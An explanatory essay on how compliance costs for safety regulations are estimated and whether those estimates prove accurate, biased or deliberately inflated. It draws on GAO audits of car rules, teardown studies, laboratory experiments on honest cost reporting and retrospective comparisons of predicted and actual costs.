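# Are Cost Estimates for Safety Requirements Accurate, and Are They Inflated to Get Requirements Dropped?

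## How the cost of a safety requirement is estimated

A safety requirement is a rule that obliges the people who make or run something to reduce a danger, for example by fitting airbags in cars, putting a guard on a machine, or testing an AI model before release. Before a regulator adopts a requirement, somebody usually estimates how much it will cost to comply. Economists call this an ex ante estimate because it is made before the requirement takes effect. The ex post cost is what compliance turns out to cost, as far as anyone can measure it.

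*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) traces the American practice to 1981, when the first of a series of executive orders required federal agencies to include a benefit-cost analysis with proposed rules. It quotes the economist Greenstone as saying that agencies do this at "the point when we know the least", since nobody has yet tried the rule. The estimate can nonetheless decide whether the requirement survives. The firms that would have to pay often know the most about the costs, so they are suspected of quoting high figures to get requirements dropped. Firms complain, in turn, that regulators base estimates on devices that work on a laboratory bench but not in a product.

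### From a device to a total

*Motor Vehicle Regulations* (1992) explains the method used for cars. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for the US Congress, wrote it after a committee chairman asked why agencies and carmakers arrived at such different costs for the same rule.

An estimator begins by choosing a means of compliance. Car standards mostly set a level of performance and leave the design to manufacturers, so the estimator has to guess what they will build, often before they have decided.

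Next, the estimator adds up the cost of the parts and the labour to make and install them. A firm pays these variable costs for every unit, and spreads the fixed costs of tooling, design and testing over all the units it makes. The estimator then adds a percentage markup to cover general overhead and the manufacturer's and dealer's profits. The result is the unit cost, in this case the cost per car.

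To get from there to the total cost, the estimator multiplies by the number of cars sold, after taking out the baseline: whatever firms would have done and spent without the requirement. If three cars in ten would have carried the device anyway, the rule is responsible only for the other seven. In symbols:

annual cost = (V × m + F ÷ Q) × N × (1 − b)

Here V is the variable cost per unit, m is the markup factor (1.5 for a markup of 50%), F is the fixed cost of one design, and Q is the number of units over which the firm spreads that cost. N is the number of units sold in a year, and b is the share of units that would have had the device anyway.

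Costs and benefits occur in different years, so the last step is to convert them to present values. A cost C incurred t years from now counts as C ÷ (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. A higher rate reduces distant sums more than near ones, so it makes requirements that cost money now and prevent harm later look less worthwhile.

### An invented example

Suppose a regulator wants a warning sensor in every new car (all figures here are invented). Parts and labour, the variable cost, come to $40 per car. Tooling and testing for one design cost $15 million, spread over 300,000 cars a year for five years, which adds $10 per car. A markup of 50% of the variable cost adds $20, bringing the unit cost to $70. The country buys a million new cars a year, and 30% of them would have had the sensor anyway, so the requirement adds it to 700,000 cars and costs $49 million a year.

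The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest alone.

| Assumption | Cost per car | Cars charged to the rule | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $70 | 700,000 | $49 million |
| Each design serves 50,000 cars a year | $120 | 700,000 | $84 million |
| No car would have had the sensor anyway | $70 | 1,000,000 | $70 million |
| 60% of cars would have had it anyway | $70 | 400,000 | $28 million |
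| Markup of 25% | $60 | 700,000 | $42 million |

Small production runs combined with a baseline of zero give $120 million, while the lower markup combined with the 60% baseline gives $24 million. Two people who agree on what the sensor is and what its parts cost can therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of five. The gap can widen further if they disagree about the device. If an engineer finds a way to do the same job with $10 of parts and labour, the starting case drops to $25 per car and $17.5 million a year.

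Discounting matters less in this example because the cost is the same every year. A cost of $49 million a year for ten years totals $490 million undiscounted, about $418 million at a 3% discount rate, and about $344 million at 7%.

### Where the numbers come from

Agency engineers, hired consultants, parts suppliers and the regulated firms all contribute figures. At the time of the GAO study, staff at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US car safety standards, estimated the cost of minor rules from a 1970s parts database, adjusted for inflation, and hired contractors for major rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle emissions, also had a database from the 1970s. Carmakers objected that such data were no longer useful because newer models had less spare room and more electronics, so adding one part meant redesigning others.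 NHTSA officials agreed that the database needed updating but doubted they could get the money, a little over $300,000.

A teardown study estimates the cost of a device without relying on the manufacturer's figures. *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Simons, 2024) describes how NHTSA's contractors do this. They dismantle the relevant parts of a finished car into individual pieces, estimate how much material was used in each piece, and multiply that by the material's price. They then estimate the labour and machine time needed to make and assemble each piece. Ideally, they do this for the same model before and after a standard took effect and attribute the difference in cost to the standard.

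A teardown needs a finished product, so it works best for estimating costs after a requirement takes effect. It can also be used beforehand if some cars on the market already have the technology. *Teardown-Based Cost Assessment for Use in Setting Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards* (2012) describes one such case, in which EPA hired the engineering firm FEV, which worked with Munro & Associates, to take apart fuel-saving technologies and price them piece by piece.

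Teardowns can also produce inaccurate estimates. A carmaker may restyle a model in the year a standard takes effect, and the contractor can then mistake styling changes for safety changes. Simons reports that this happened with a roof strength standard. Teardowns also estimate the cost of parts rather than the price a buyer pays. To estimate that price, NHTSA multiplies the variable cost by 1.51, a factor derived from manufacturers' accounts and dealers' margins. According to GAO, NHTSA used the same method before and after a rule, so an error in the markup would affect both estimates and comparing them would not reveal it.

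The baseline is probably the least certain number, because nobody can observe what firms would have done without the rule. By convention, Simons takes the share of cars that already had a device just before NHTSA formally proposed the rule and assumes that share would have stayed the same. By this method, antilock brakes and electronic stability control added about $505 to the average passenger car of model year 2019, but only $175 of that counts as a cost of the standard. Holding the share constant may attribute too much of the cost to the rule, since popular equipment tends to spread anyway. Counting only from the day the rule took effect would attribute too little, because carmakers redesign early for rules they expect.

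### Why agencies and carmakers disagreed

When carmakers commented on costs, their figures were usually higher than the agencies'. GAO gives the example of a driver's-side airbag, which NHTSA priced at $220 and the industry at more than twice as much. The auditors found that the two sides used different assumptions, but did not conclude that anybody was lying. Most of those assumptions appear in the invented example above.

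One disagreement was about production volume. NHTSA assumed runs of at least 300,000 cars, and carmakers answered that most of their product lines sold fewer. NHTSA replied that a handful of suppliers make the part for all the carmakers. Both may have been right, but about different costs. A supplier can spread its tooling costs over the whole industry, while the cost of fitting the part into a model can be spread only over that model's sales.

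NHTSA and EPA also used different markups. NHTSA added 33% for the manufacturer and 14% for the dealer, which multiply to a factor of about 1.5. EPA added 19% and 6%, a factor of 1.26. The $40 sensor would have cost the buyer about $60 under NHTSA's markups and $50 under EPA's, excluding tooling. Part of the difference arose because EPA left out dealers' overhead, reasoning that an extra emissions part does not change what it costs to run a dealership.

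EPA and the car industry also estimated costs for different points in time, and a first-year estimate can differ from a long-run one even if both are right. EPA estimated that a system for capturing fuel vapour during refuelling would cost $17 per car, and later lowered this to $12. Consultants to the manufacturers' association reported industry figures of $40 to $85 for large manufacturers. Another study for the association put the cost at $80 at first, but at less than half that once designers had built the system into new models.

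GAO found that carmakers and regulators shared little of the data that might have narrowed these gaps. Carmakers kept their costs and production plans secret from competitors. Until recently, EPA had not asked for confidential figures, because it wanted manufacturers' comments on the public record. NHTSA asked for them only when manufacturers objected strongly without supporting data. Neither side knew much about how the other calculated costs. General Motors kept its accounts by department, so even the company itself had difficulty working out what one rule cost per car.

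The auditors also found that carmakers seldom argued about cost in public. They did not want to appear to oppose safety to save money, and a 1974 law required any manufacturer that contested a safety standard on cost to publish detailed cost information. No manufacturer had tried to block a safety rule strictly on cost since at least 1980. This is some evidence against the view that industry fights every rule with alarming cost estimates, but it covers only formal objections in one sector, and a firm can object to the cost indirectly by complaining about deadlines or feasibility.

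GAO could not determine whose estimates were more accurate, because carmakers include the cost of most safety equipment in the price of the car. The available figures can also conflict, as they do for the high-mounted rear brake light. NHTSA had predicted a cost of $4.13 to $7.07, and the industry $8 to $17. In a later evaluation, NHTSA put the cost at about $9, above its prediction and near the bottom of the industry's range, though inflation may explain some of the increase. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, using industry data, published a figure of $27.

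### How an estimate can end a requirement

The effect of a cost estimate depends on the rule the regulator uses to decide. Under a simple cost-benefit test, the regulator adopts a requirement if its benefits exceed its costs. Suppose the invented sensor prevents harm worth $60 million a year. The requirement passes if the estimate is $49 million and fails if it is $84 million, and the two estimates differ only in the length of the production run. Some of the statutes that EPA administers forbid it to consider cost when it sets a standard, but the agency must still prepare the analysis, as GAO noted. EPA officials said they used it to rank the alternatives.

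Under other laws, the test is whether compliance is practicable. US car safety standards must be "practicable" by statute, and Congress listed "economic practicability" as one of four factors to weigh in setting fuel economy standards. A legislature can also make impracticality an exception, which leaves the requirement in force but excuses anyone who shows that compliance would be impractical. These tests don't require putting a value on a life, but the argument is then almost entirely about the cost and difficulty of compliance, which the regulated firm knows best.

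British workplace law is stricter with firms, requiring employers to reduce risks to as low as is reasonably practicable. In the leading case, Edwards v. National Coal Board (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. It held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble a measure would take, and may decline the measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces this law, a firm's ability to afford the measure does not count. The age of a plant can matter, because adding a measure to an old plant may cost so much more than designing it into a new one that the law requires it only in the new one.

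HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies the test to a hypothetical chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a chance of 1 in 100,000 each year over a life of 25 years. At HSE's 2003 values for deaths and injuries, eliminating that risk is worth £9,283. A measure costing more would fail a plain cost-benefit test, but HSE multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor, which it thinks is unlikely to exceed 10 in such a case, so the firm might have to spend up to about £93,000. HSE notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what counts as gross disproportion, so the factor is open to argument.

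With the multiplier, many measures are still required even if their cost is moderately overestimated, for whatever reason. A firm could estimate £60,000 for a measure that really costs £20,000 and still have to adopt it. But the multiplier only raises the cost above which a measure can be dropped, so a firm facing a true cost of £80,000 still gains by claiming £100,000.

### Inaccurate, biased or inflated

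People who distrust cost estimates tend to run three claims together, and each needs its own evidence.

Estimates are inaccurate if they are too high or too low. If half of them are $10 too high and the other half $10 too low, they are all inaccurate, but their average error is zero. A retrospective comparison of ex ante estimates with ex post costs can show such errors, provided the ex post figures are reliable.

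Estimates are biased if their average error differs from zero. Establishing bias requires many estimates, chosen fairly, because a collection of notorious cases will reflect whatever made them notorious. Honest estimates can still be biased. Simons uses an average cost reduction of about 7% each time the cumulative output of a safety device doubles, and estimators who leave out this learning effect will tend to overestimate costs for later years.

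An inflated estimate is one that the estimator deliberately set higher than the cost they expected. Regulators can inflate estimates as well as firms. Fraas and colleagues report the suggestion that agencies sometimes choose high cost assumptions to protect a rule from challenge in court, not to get it dropped. Showing that an estimate was inflated requires evidence of what the estimator believed at the time, such as a lower figure in an internal memo than in the public comment. The eventual cost cannot show this, because a firm may inflate its estimate and still end up too low if the work proves harder than anyone expected.

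## Why estimates go wrong: incentives, new technology and experiments on honest reporting

Several common causes push cost estimates mostly in one direction, and only some involve dishonesty. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) describes most of the causes in the table, and Fraas and colleagues later collected others.

| Cause | Usual direction | Does anyone have to misstate what they believe? |
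|---|---|---|
| Firms supply the data and want the requirement dropped | Up | Yes, if they exaggerate |
| Estimators price technology that already exists | Up | No |
| Agencies choose cautious figures in case of a lawsuit | Up | Sometimes |
| Firms contest only the estimates that are too low | Up | No |
| Agencies soften a rule and keep the old estimate | Up | No |
| Estimators leave out disruption, management time and lost opportunities | Down | No |
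| Sponsors want approval | Down | Sometimes |
| Planners pick whichever option has the lowest estimate | Down | No |
| Estimators get the baseline or the rate of compliance wrong | Either | No |

### What pushes estimates up

Regulators get most of their cost data, directly or indirectly, from the industry they regulate. For a rule on pulp and paper mills, EPA asked for help from the main trade association, which could collect figures from its members. EPA also hires contractors, who hire industry experts, often former industry employees. An agency can therefore repeat the industry's errors even if its staff distrust the industry's public claims.

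A firm can overestimate the cost of a proposed rule without lying. Its analyst may simply quote the price of an off-the-shelf device. Engineers might find a much cheaper method, but their time costs money and the proposal may be changed or dropped, so the firm has little reason to have them look for one until the rule is final. Harrington and colleagues retell an extreme case from the 1970s, when officials setting a limit for the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle relied on an estimate that a strict limit would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Once the limit was official, farmers found ways to adapt and had to destroy only three.

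Regulators also base their estimates on existing technology, partly for legal reasons. Many American pollution statutes refer to technology that is "available" or "achievable", so the agency has to identify a device that can meet the standard, and it estimates the cost of using that device. Firms are free to comply in other ways, and will use the device only if they find nothing cheaper. If the device works as expected, the estimate is therefore a maximum. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that analysts at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets American workplace standards, similarly concentrated on conventional controls, because the agency might later have to prove in court that compliance was feasible.

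Some agencies openly aim to estimate the maximum cost. Staff at the EPA division that limits industrial water pollution, for example, told Harrington and colleagues that they try to give an upper bound. If a requirement's benefits far exceed its costs, a high estimate won't change the decision, so analysts have little reason to refine it.

An agency with no preference for high figures can still overestimate costs on average, without anyone being dishonest, because firms look for errors that hurt them. Suppose many requirements each cost $50 million, and the agency first estimates half of them at $30 million and half at $70 million. Firms protest against the low estimates, and the agency corrects them to $50 million, but nobody protests against the high ones. The published estimates then average $60 million, which is $10 million too high.

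Agencies often soften a proposed rule before adopting it, sometimes days before publication and without consulting their economists. Harrington and colleagues cite a study that found cost-saving changes in all twelve rules it examined. If the published estimate still describes the stricter draft, it will later look like an overestimate because the adopted rule was weaker. It is unclear how often agencies fail to update the estimate. Harrington and colleagues knew of no formal study of this and relied on anecdotes, which they thought were fairly strong.

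Delay can also make an accurate estimate look inflated. Suppose an industry warns that a requirement would be ruinously expensive and wins a postponement of several years, during which engineers develop a cheaper method. When the requirement takes effect and costs little, critics conclude that the industry exaggerated, even though the cost might have been close to the industry's figure if the regulator had acted at once.

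### What pushes them down

Agencies routinely count equipment and running costs. According to Harrington and colleagues, they rarely count government spending on monitoring and enforcement, and they leave out disrupted production, managers' time and the investments that firms give up. Fraas and colleagues add that analysts who look only at the long run miss the short-run costs of adjustment.

It isn't clear how much these omissions matter. In two economy-wide models from 1990, the long-run cost of regulation to society was 30% to 50% higher than direct spending on compliance, but nobody had checked such models against real outcomes. Researchers who looked for hidden costs in industrial accounts got conflicting results. Each reported dollar of pollution spending was associated with as much as $12 of total cost in one study of the steel industry, but only 80 cents in a study of eleven industries,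 possibly because savings elsewhere in the plant offset part of the expense.

Officials who want a requirement adopted have a motive to underestimate its cost. They may choose optimistic assumptions, much as promoters of public works have understated costs to get construction started. But Harrington and colleagues point out that a regulated firm will usually complain if an estimate is too low, whereas a contractor on a public project shares the promoter's interest in keeping quiet about rising costs.

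Some firms want the requirement and gain from a low estimate. A firm that can comply cheaply may welcome a rule that raises its rivals' costs. Harrington and colleagues suggest that the chemical company du Pont may have seen the phase-out of CFCs (refrigerants that damage the ozone layer) this way because it owned patents on promising substitutes.

Planners can also underestimate costs when the estimators are honest, through a form of what economists call the winner's curse. Suppose two devices would each cost $50, and an engineer's estimate for each is equally likely to be $40 or $60. Neither estimate is biased. But a planner who chooses the device with the lower estimate will pick one estimated at $40 three times out of four, so the chosen device's estimate averages $45. Adding a third device lowers the average to $42.50. The error grows as the planner compares more options and as the estimates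 become less certain.

### Learning and new technology

Many products become cheaper as firms make more of them. The experience curve expresses this as a fixed percentage fall in unit cost each time cumulative output, meaning all the units made so far, doubles:

unit cost = C × (1 − s)^d, where d = log₂(X ÷ X₀)

C is the unit cost when cumulative output is X₀, and s is the fraction by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. X is cumulative output at the later date, and d is the number of doublings from X₀ to X.

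Suppose the invented warning sensor from the previous section costs $70 per car once manufacturers have made a million sensors, and they make a million a year. After ten years they have made ten million, which is about 3.3 doublings. If the unit cost falls 7% with each doubling, the average that Simons uses for car safety devices, it drops to about $55. The annual cost of the requirement then falls from $49 million to $38.5 million, so an estimate that assumed a constant cost would be 27% too high by the tenth year. If the unit cost fell 20% with each doubling, the sensor would cost $33.

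How far the cost falls depends as much on how many units manufacturers have already made as on the learning rate. If they had already made ten million sensors when the requirement took effect, making another ten million would double cumulative production once, and the cost would fall only to $65. Ignoring learning therefore produces larger overestimates for new devices than for mature ones.

The formula describes steady improvement in one product. It doesn't predict a switch to a different one, such as the refrigerant that replaced CFCs in most new American car air conditioners from 1991. In 1986, nobody had a commercial process for making that refrigerant. Hopes for new technology can also make estimates too low. When OSHA limited workers' exposure to lead, it expected new smelting processes to help firms comply. The only American smelter to use one of them went bankrupt in the mid-1980s,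 and another process was still "on the horizon" years later. Harrington and colleagues conclude that compliance costs will probably fall over time, but that nobody can say how fast.

### When exaggeration pays

A simple model shows when a firm gains by inflating its estimate. The model covers one year and treats the carmakers as a single firm, which knows the sensor will cost it $49 million. Everyone agrees that the benefit is $60 million. The regulator cannot observe the cost, so it adopts the requirement if the firm reports $60 million or less and drops it if the firm reports more. The firm therefore pays $49 million if it reports honestly and nothing if it reports $61 million, unless an audit exposes the report as false. In that case the regulator adopts the requirement anyway and fines the firm.

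Let c be the true cost, F the fine, and p the chance that an audit exposes a false report. Honesty costs the firm c, while exaggeration costs it p × (c + F) on average. A firm that cares only about money will exaggerate if

p × (c + F) < c, which is the same as p < c ÷ (c + F)

With a fine of $100 million, exaggeration pays if the chance of detection is below 49 ÷ 149, or about 33%. If the chance is 10%, the fine must exceed $441 million, nine times the cost of complying, to make honesty cheaper.

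The firm benefits from exaggerating only if the true cost is below $60 million and the exaggeration raises the reported cost above that amount. With a smaller exaggeration, the firm would risk the fine and still have to comply. If the true cost is already above $60 million, the firm doesn't need to lie.

Now suppose the fine is three times the overstatement. A firm with a true cost of $49 million has to overstate it by about $11 million, so it risks a $33 million fine and will exaggerate if the chance of detection is below 60%. If the true cost is $20 million, the firm has to add $40 million and risks a $120 million fine, so it will exaggerate only if the chance is below 14%. With fines of this kind, firms are most tempted to exaggerate when the true cost is just below the benefit. Society also loses least in these cases, since dropping the $49 million requirement loses $11 million in net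 benefit, compared with $40 million for the $20 million requirement.

A regulator who suspects exaggeration might cut every reported cost by 20%. The firm would then report $76 million instead of $61 million and get the requirement dropped again. But if an honest firm reported its true cost of $70 million, the regulator would treat it as $56 million and adopt a requirement that costs more than it is worth.

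Audits work better, but only if the auditor can prove that a report is false. In the earlier example, assuming short production runs raised the estimate from $49 million to $84 million. A firm could submit the higher figure with correct arithmetic and an assumption that is unlikely but not provably false. The chance of a fine would then be close to zero, however large the fine, so auditors have to challenge the assumptions as well as check the arithmetic.

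Rival firms can raise the chance of detection. If an audit catches a false report 10% of the time and a rival independently exposes it 30% of the time, the combined chance is 37%, which is enough to make exaggeration unprofitable on average if the fine is $100 million. This safeguard fails if every firm in the industry dislikes the requirement, or if they all report through one trade association and the regulator has no separate figures to compare.

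Suppliers have the opposite motive to carmakers, because they sell more sensors if the requirement passes. A supplier's offer to equip the whole fleet for $45 million would make a claim of $61 million hard to defend. But the supplier may quote a low price now and raise it once carmakers have to buy, so the regulator should give more weight to a binding offer than to an opinion.

The regulator can also change what the firm gains from its report. Harrington and colleagues describe work on pollution by the economist Kwerel (1977). If the regulator plans to charge for each unit of pollution, firms gain by understating their costs, because it will set a lower charge if it thinks pollution is cheap to cut. If it plans to issue a limited number of tradable permits, firms gain by overstating their costs, because it will issue more permits if it thinks pollution is expensive to cut. Kwerel showed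 that a suitable combination of charges and permits puts honest reporting in firms' best interest.

### Experiments in which only one person knows the cost

The model assumes that firms will lie whenever they benefit from it. Accounting researchers have tested a similar assumption about individuals in laboratory experiments, where the experimenter knows the true cost and can measure exactly how much participants misstate it.

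*Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (Evans, Hannan and colleagues, 2001) used a design that many later experiments have copied. A participant plays a manager who alone knows what production will cost. The manager asks headquarters for money to cover that cost and keeps whatever is left over. In the basic version, headquarters pays any amount within a known range and never learns the true cost. A purely selfish manager would always ask for the maximum, but participants often asked for less.

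Researchers usually report the overstatement as a share of the largest overstatement possible. If the true cost is 4,500 and the highest cost a manager can report is 6,000, a manager who reports 5,700 has overstated by 1,200 out of a possible 1,500, or 80%.

In *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*, Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) repeated the basic design with 174 undergraduates, half of them managers and half passive assistants. Over six rounds, the managers reported costs between 4,000 and 6,000 units of a laboratory currency. They knew they would be paid for one round chosen at random, in which each 100 units of overstatement earned them 83 cents on top of a base of $8.33. Managers who kept the whole surplus from overstating costs did so by 81% of the maximum possible, which was worth about $8. Those who had to split the surplus with their assistant overstated by 90% of the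 maximum, although the experimenters had adjusted the exchange rate so that the same overstatement earned the manager the same amount either way.

Church and colleagues argue that sharing the money gave managers an excuse to overstate costs. Of the 44 managers who shared, 43 believed that their assistant would prefer an overstated cost. In a second experiment, managers reported more honestly if they knew that their assistant preferred the truth. If the same applies in companies, an employee may find it easier to exaggerate on behalf of colleagues than for personal gain. However, the difference between 81% and 90% is weak evidence, because it was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which the researchers used because they had predicted the direction.

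In Douthit and Stevens (2015), *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, a manager submitted a budget for a project to an owner, who could refuse to fund it. Each project earned 200 experimental dollars and cost between 0 and 200, and only the manager knew the cost. If the owner refused, neither earned anything from the project. The participants were students, who had a new partner in each of 20 rounds and earned about $20 on average, plus a $10 attendance fee.

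Some managers had to state the cost as a fact. Others only proposed how much of the profit the owner should get, so they could be greedy without lying. The researchers also varied whether managers knew how much the owner started with. In a second experiment, they let the owner set the manager's salary.

| Condition | Share claimed when the manager states a cost | Share claimed when the manager only proposes a split |
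|---|---|---|
| Manager knows the owner's starting money | 49% | 56% |
| Owner's starting money hidden | 41% | 61% |
| Hidden, and the owner sets the manager's salary | 51% | 66% |

Managers took less in every condition when taking more required a false statement, so honesty seems to restrain people separately from fairness. The effect was only marginally significant when managers knew how much money the owner started with. An earlier experiment by Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008) found no such effect when the owner could refuse, and participants' answers afterwards suggested that they saw the exchange as a negotiation rather than a question of ethics. Some firms may plausibly see public comments on a proposed rule the same way, as an opening bid.

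Owners in the first experiment of Douthit and Stevens refused between 22% and 34% of budgets, even though accepting could never lose them money. This risk of refusal discourages large exaggerations by managers in the laboratory, who want the project to go ahead. It doesn't discourage a firm that opposes a safety requirement, because the firm wants the regulator to refuse the requirement and so has reason to exaggerate its cost greatly.

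### How far honesty goes

In other kinds of experiments, people also lie less than self-interest alone would predict. The economist Johannes Abeler and his co-authors combined data from 90 studies in economics, psychology and sociology, and concluded that people tell the truth mainly because they want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

Wanting to appear honest and wanting to be honest can have very different effects on cost estimates. In *Honest Lies*, an experiment in which people predicted die rolls and then reported the results themselves, 95% of participants gave up some money to appear honest, but only 44% showed a preference for being honest. Once they had established the appearance, people cheated as much as they could. Someone who cared only about appearing honest would submit a cost estimate that was high but looked reasonable, which is the kind auditors have most trouble proving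 false.

*Honesty Is the Best Policy–When There Is Money in It* tested whether incentive pay, peers' behaviour and the effectiveness of audits affect how honestly people report costs. Participants reported less truthfully when more of their pay depended on the report. Honest peers made them more truthful, but this effect was weaker when the incentives were strong. More effective audits had no significant effect, which fits poorly with the model above, though one null result cannot rule out an effect at other penalties or rates of detection.

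In *The Behavioral Effect of Cost Targets on Managerial Cost Reporting Honesty*, Newman tested whether headquarters could get managers to report costs more honestly by announcing a cost target that had no effect on anyone's pay. Participants reported most honestly when the target was moderate. A regulator might get a similar effect by publishing its own reasonable estimate before asking firms for theirs, but the participants in the experiment were not trying to stop a regulation.

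### Overestimates without lying

People can also persuade themselves that a convenient figure is the right one. Douthit and Stevens cite an experiment by Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996) on dividing a sum of money. Participants offered their partners less when they had private information that made a low offer look fair. In another experiment they cite, by Dana and colleagues (2007), people chose not to learn how their decisions affected others, which let them avoid thinking about fairness. Church and colleagues describe Diekmann's (1997) finding that people judge a generous share to be fairer when it goes to their own group than when it goes to themselves.

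None of these researchers asked anyone to estimate the cost of a safety device, so applying their results to regulation is an extrapolation. But cost estimates offer similar opportunities for bias. An engineer who expects a requirement to be a nuisance can choose assumptions about production volume, markup and baseline that each raise the estimate slightly, and sincerely believe the large overestimate that results. The same engineer working for a company that sells the device might choose assumptions that lower the estimate.

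### From students to firms

The students in these experiments could gain a few dollars by exaggerating, while a firm can save tens of millions. The finding on incentive pay suggests that people become less honest as the reward grows, but experimenters have compared only small rewards. Firms also divide the work of estimating, so the total exaggeration can be larger than any one person's. An engineer can add a safety margin, a finance department can add another, and a trade association can choose the highest figures it receives.

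Other differences could make firms more honest than students. Companies deal with the same regulator for decades and have lawyers who worry about false statements. In the experiments, by contrast, participants were kept anonymous and their partners were changed so that reputation would not matter.

Students playing managers in the experiments also know the exact cost before they report it, so every overstatement is intentional. Firms seldom have an exact figure, and GAO found that even General Motors had trouble producing one. A firm's estimate can be far too high because nobody in the company knew the cost. Researchers therefore cannot use the students' overstatements, measured as a share of the maximum possible, to predict how many industry estimates are deliberately inflated.

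## Predicted and actual costs compared across regulations

Laboratory experiments with students can show that people exaggerate, but measuring how far predicted costs differ from what firms go on to spend requires checking real rules. Researchers have checked surprisingly few. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had reviewed 190 American rules since 1981 with costs or benefits above $100 million a year for businesses or for state and local governments, according to its *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations*. As far as OMB knew, nobody had gone back to check most of them, and agencies had no general duty to do so. Harrington and colleagues add that agencies have little reason to volunteer, since a check uses resources and may embarrass them. Independent researchers have therefore done most of the detailed work.

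The earliest comparison Harrington and colleagues knew of was done in 1980 by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett. It compared EPA's forecasts of what whole industrial sectors would spend on pollution-control equipment with what the sectors reported spending. The forecasts ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and more were too high than too low. Industry's own overestimates were somewhat larger. But the spending figures came partly from a census survey that didn't record which rule a firm was complying with, so the comparison provides little information about the cost of any one rule.

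In 1997, Goodstein and Hodges looked at a dozen EPA and OSHA rules and found that most cost less than predicted, which they attributed to new technology. Harrington and colleagues objected that Goodstein and Hodges hadn't dealt with the baseline, that some of the predictions they used came from industry, and that in some cases they had compared a forecast with a later forecast instead of an actual cost.

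### Unit and total costs of 25 rules

To avoid these problems, Harrington and colleagues used only regulators' estimates and required a fairly detailed study of each rule after it took effect. They asked more than 50 experts for suggestions. Several experts believed good evidence existed for a particular rule, but the researchers found none. Their final sample had ten EPA rules, eight OSHA rules, four from California and three from other countries. They called an estimate accurate if the later cost fell within its stated range or, when the regulator had given a single figure, within 25% of that figure.

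They also had to decide which cost to compare, and one of their hypothetical cases shows how the same estimate can be right, too high or too low depending on the measure. A regulator expects 100 plants to cut their pollution from 100 units a day to 25, at $200,000 per plant. That comes to $20 million for a cut of 7,500 units, or about $2,700 per unit. In fact, there are 200 plants, each emitting only 50 units a day, and each can comply for $100,000. The total cost is still $20 million, as predicted, and the cost per plant is half the prediction. But the plants cut only 5,000 units between them, so each unit costs $4,000, about 50% more than predicted.

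Harrington and colleagues therefore judged the unit cost, the total cost and the size of the reduction separately. Unit cost usually meant the cost per unit of pollution removed, but could also mean the cost per vehicle or per acre.

| What the regulator estimated | Too high | About right | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cost, all 25 rules | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost, all 25 rules | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
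| Unit cost, 18 EPA and OSHA rules | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost, 18 EPA and OSHA rules | 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Size of the reduction, 18 EPA and OSHA rules | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

These counts come from the rule-by-rule results in the 1999 working paper. Later summaries give different counts, and so does the paper's abstract, which gives 6 as the number of rules whose total costs regulators underestimated. The detailed results show only 2 such rules, and 6 is the number whose unit costs were underestimated.

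For the EPA and OSHA rules, the unit cost estimates didn't tend to be too high or too low, but the total cost estimates tended to be too high. This is mostly because the agencies often expected a rule to change more than it did, as the last row of the table shows. As in the sensor example, an agency that misjudges the baseline can get the total badly wrong even if its unit cost is exactly right.

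Poor compliance also makes estimates of total cost look too high, because firms that ignore a rule spend nothing on it. Harrington and colleagues counted such cases as overestimates of total cost, but pointed out that society also got less than the agency had promised. Underestimating the unit cost can even lead an agency to overestimate the total, because firms may avoid a safety measure that turns out to be more expensive than expected, or find a weaker substitute.

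If this explanation is right, agencies should overestimate benefits too, and there is some evidence that they do. The Cato Institute's *Presume Much* describes case studies by the research group Resources for the Future that compared predicted and actual benefits for 22 rules or parts of rules. Regulators overestimated the benefits by 25% or more in ten cases, were about right in six and underestimated them in six. So a rule that costs less than predicted isn't necessarily a better bargain than the agency thought, because its benefits may also be smaller.

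Accuracy also varied with the type of rule. Eight of the 25 rules used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits or road tolls, and regulators overestimated the cost of seven of them. For the other 17, unit cost estimates were too high for five rules, about right for six and too low for six. Incentives let firms find the cheapest way to comply, which makes the cost hard to predict and probably lower than predicted. Harrington and colleagues worried that their sample had too many incentive-based rules, because permit prices are easy to look up and economists like to study such rules. Most safety requirements tell firms to fit a device or meet a standard, so the other 17 rules are probably a better guide to them. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain much of the pattern, and Simpson, another economist, has questioned on statistical grounds whether such counts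 show a bias.

Estimates of total cost seem to have improved. All five of the federal rules from before 1981, when the White House began to review agencies' analyses more closely, cost less in total than estimated. For the later federal rules with a clear result, five estimates were too high, four about right and two too low. The improvement came from better forecasts of how much change a rule would produce, and unit cost estimates got no better.

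### Vinyl chloride and cotton dust

Workplace rules resemble most safety requirements more than pollution permits do. Six of the eight OSHA cases come from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) report *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), which compared OSHA's predictions with what happened in the affected industries.

Vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, causes a rare liver cancer. In 1974, OSHA proposed to limit workers' exposure to one part per million. Its consultant advised that this was infeasible and estimated that looser limits would still cost about $100 million a year. OSHA adopted the strict limit anyway. Within a year, the industry had a commercial "stripping" process that improved PVC resin production and reduced exposure. Researchers at the Wharton School later put the cost of complying at about $20 million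 a year, a fifth of the consultant's estimate for the looser limits.

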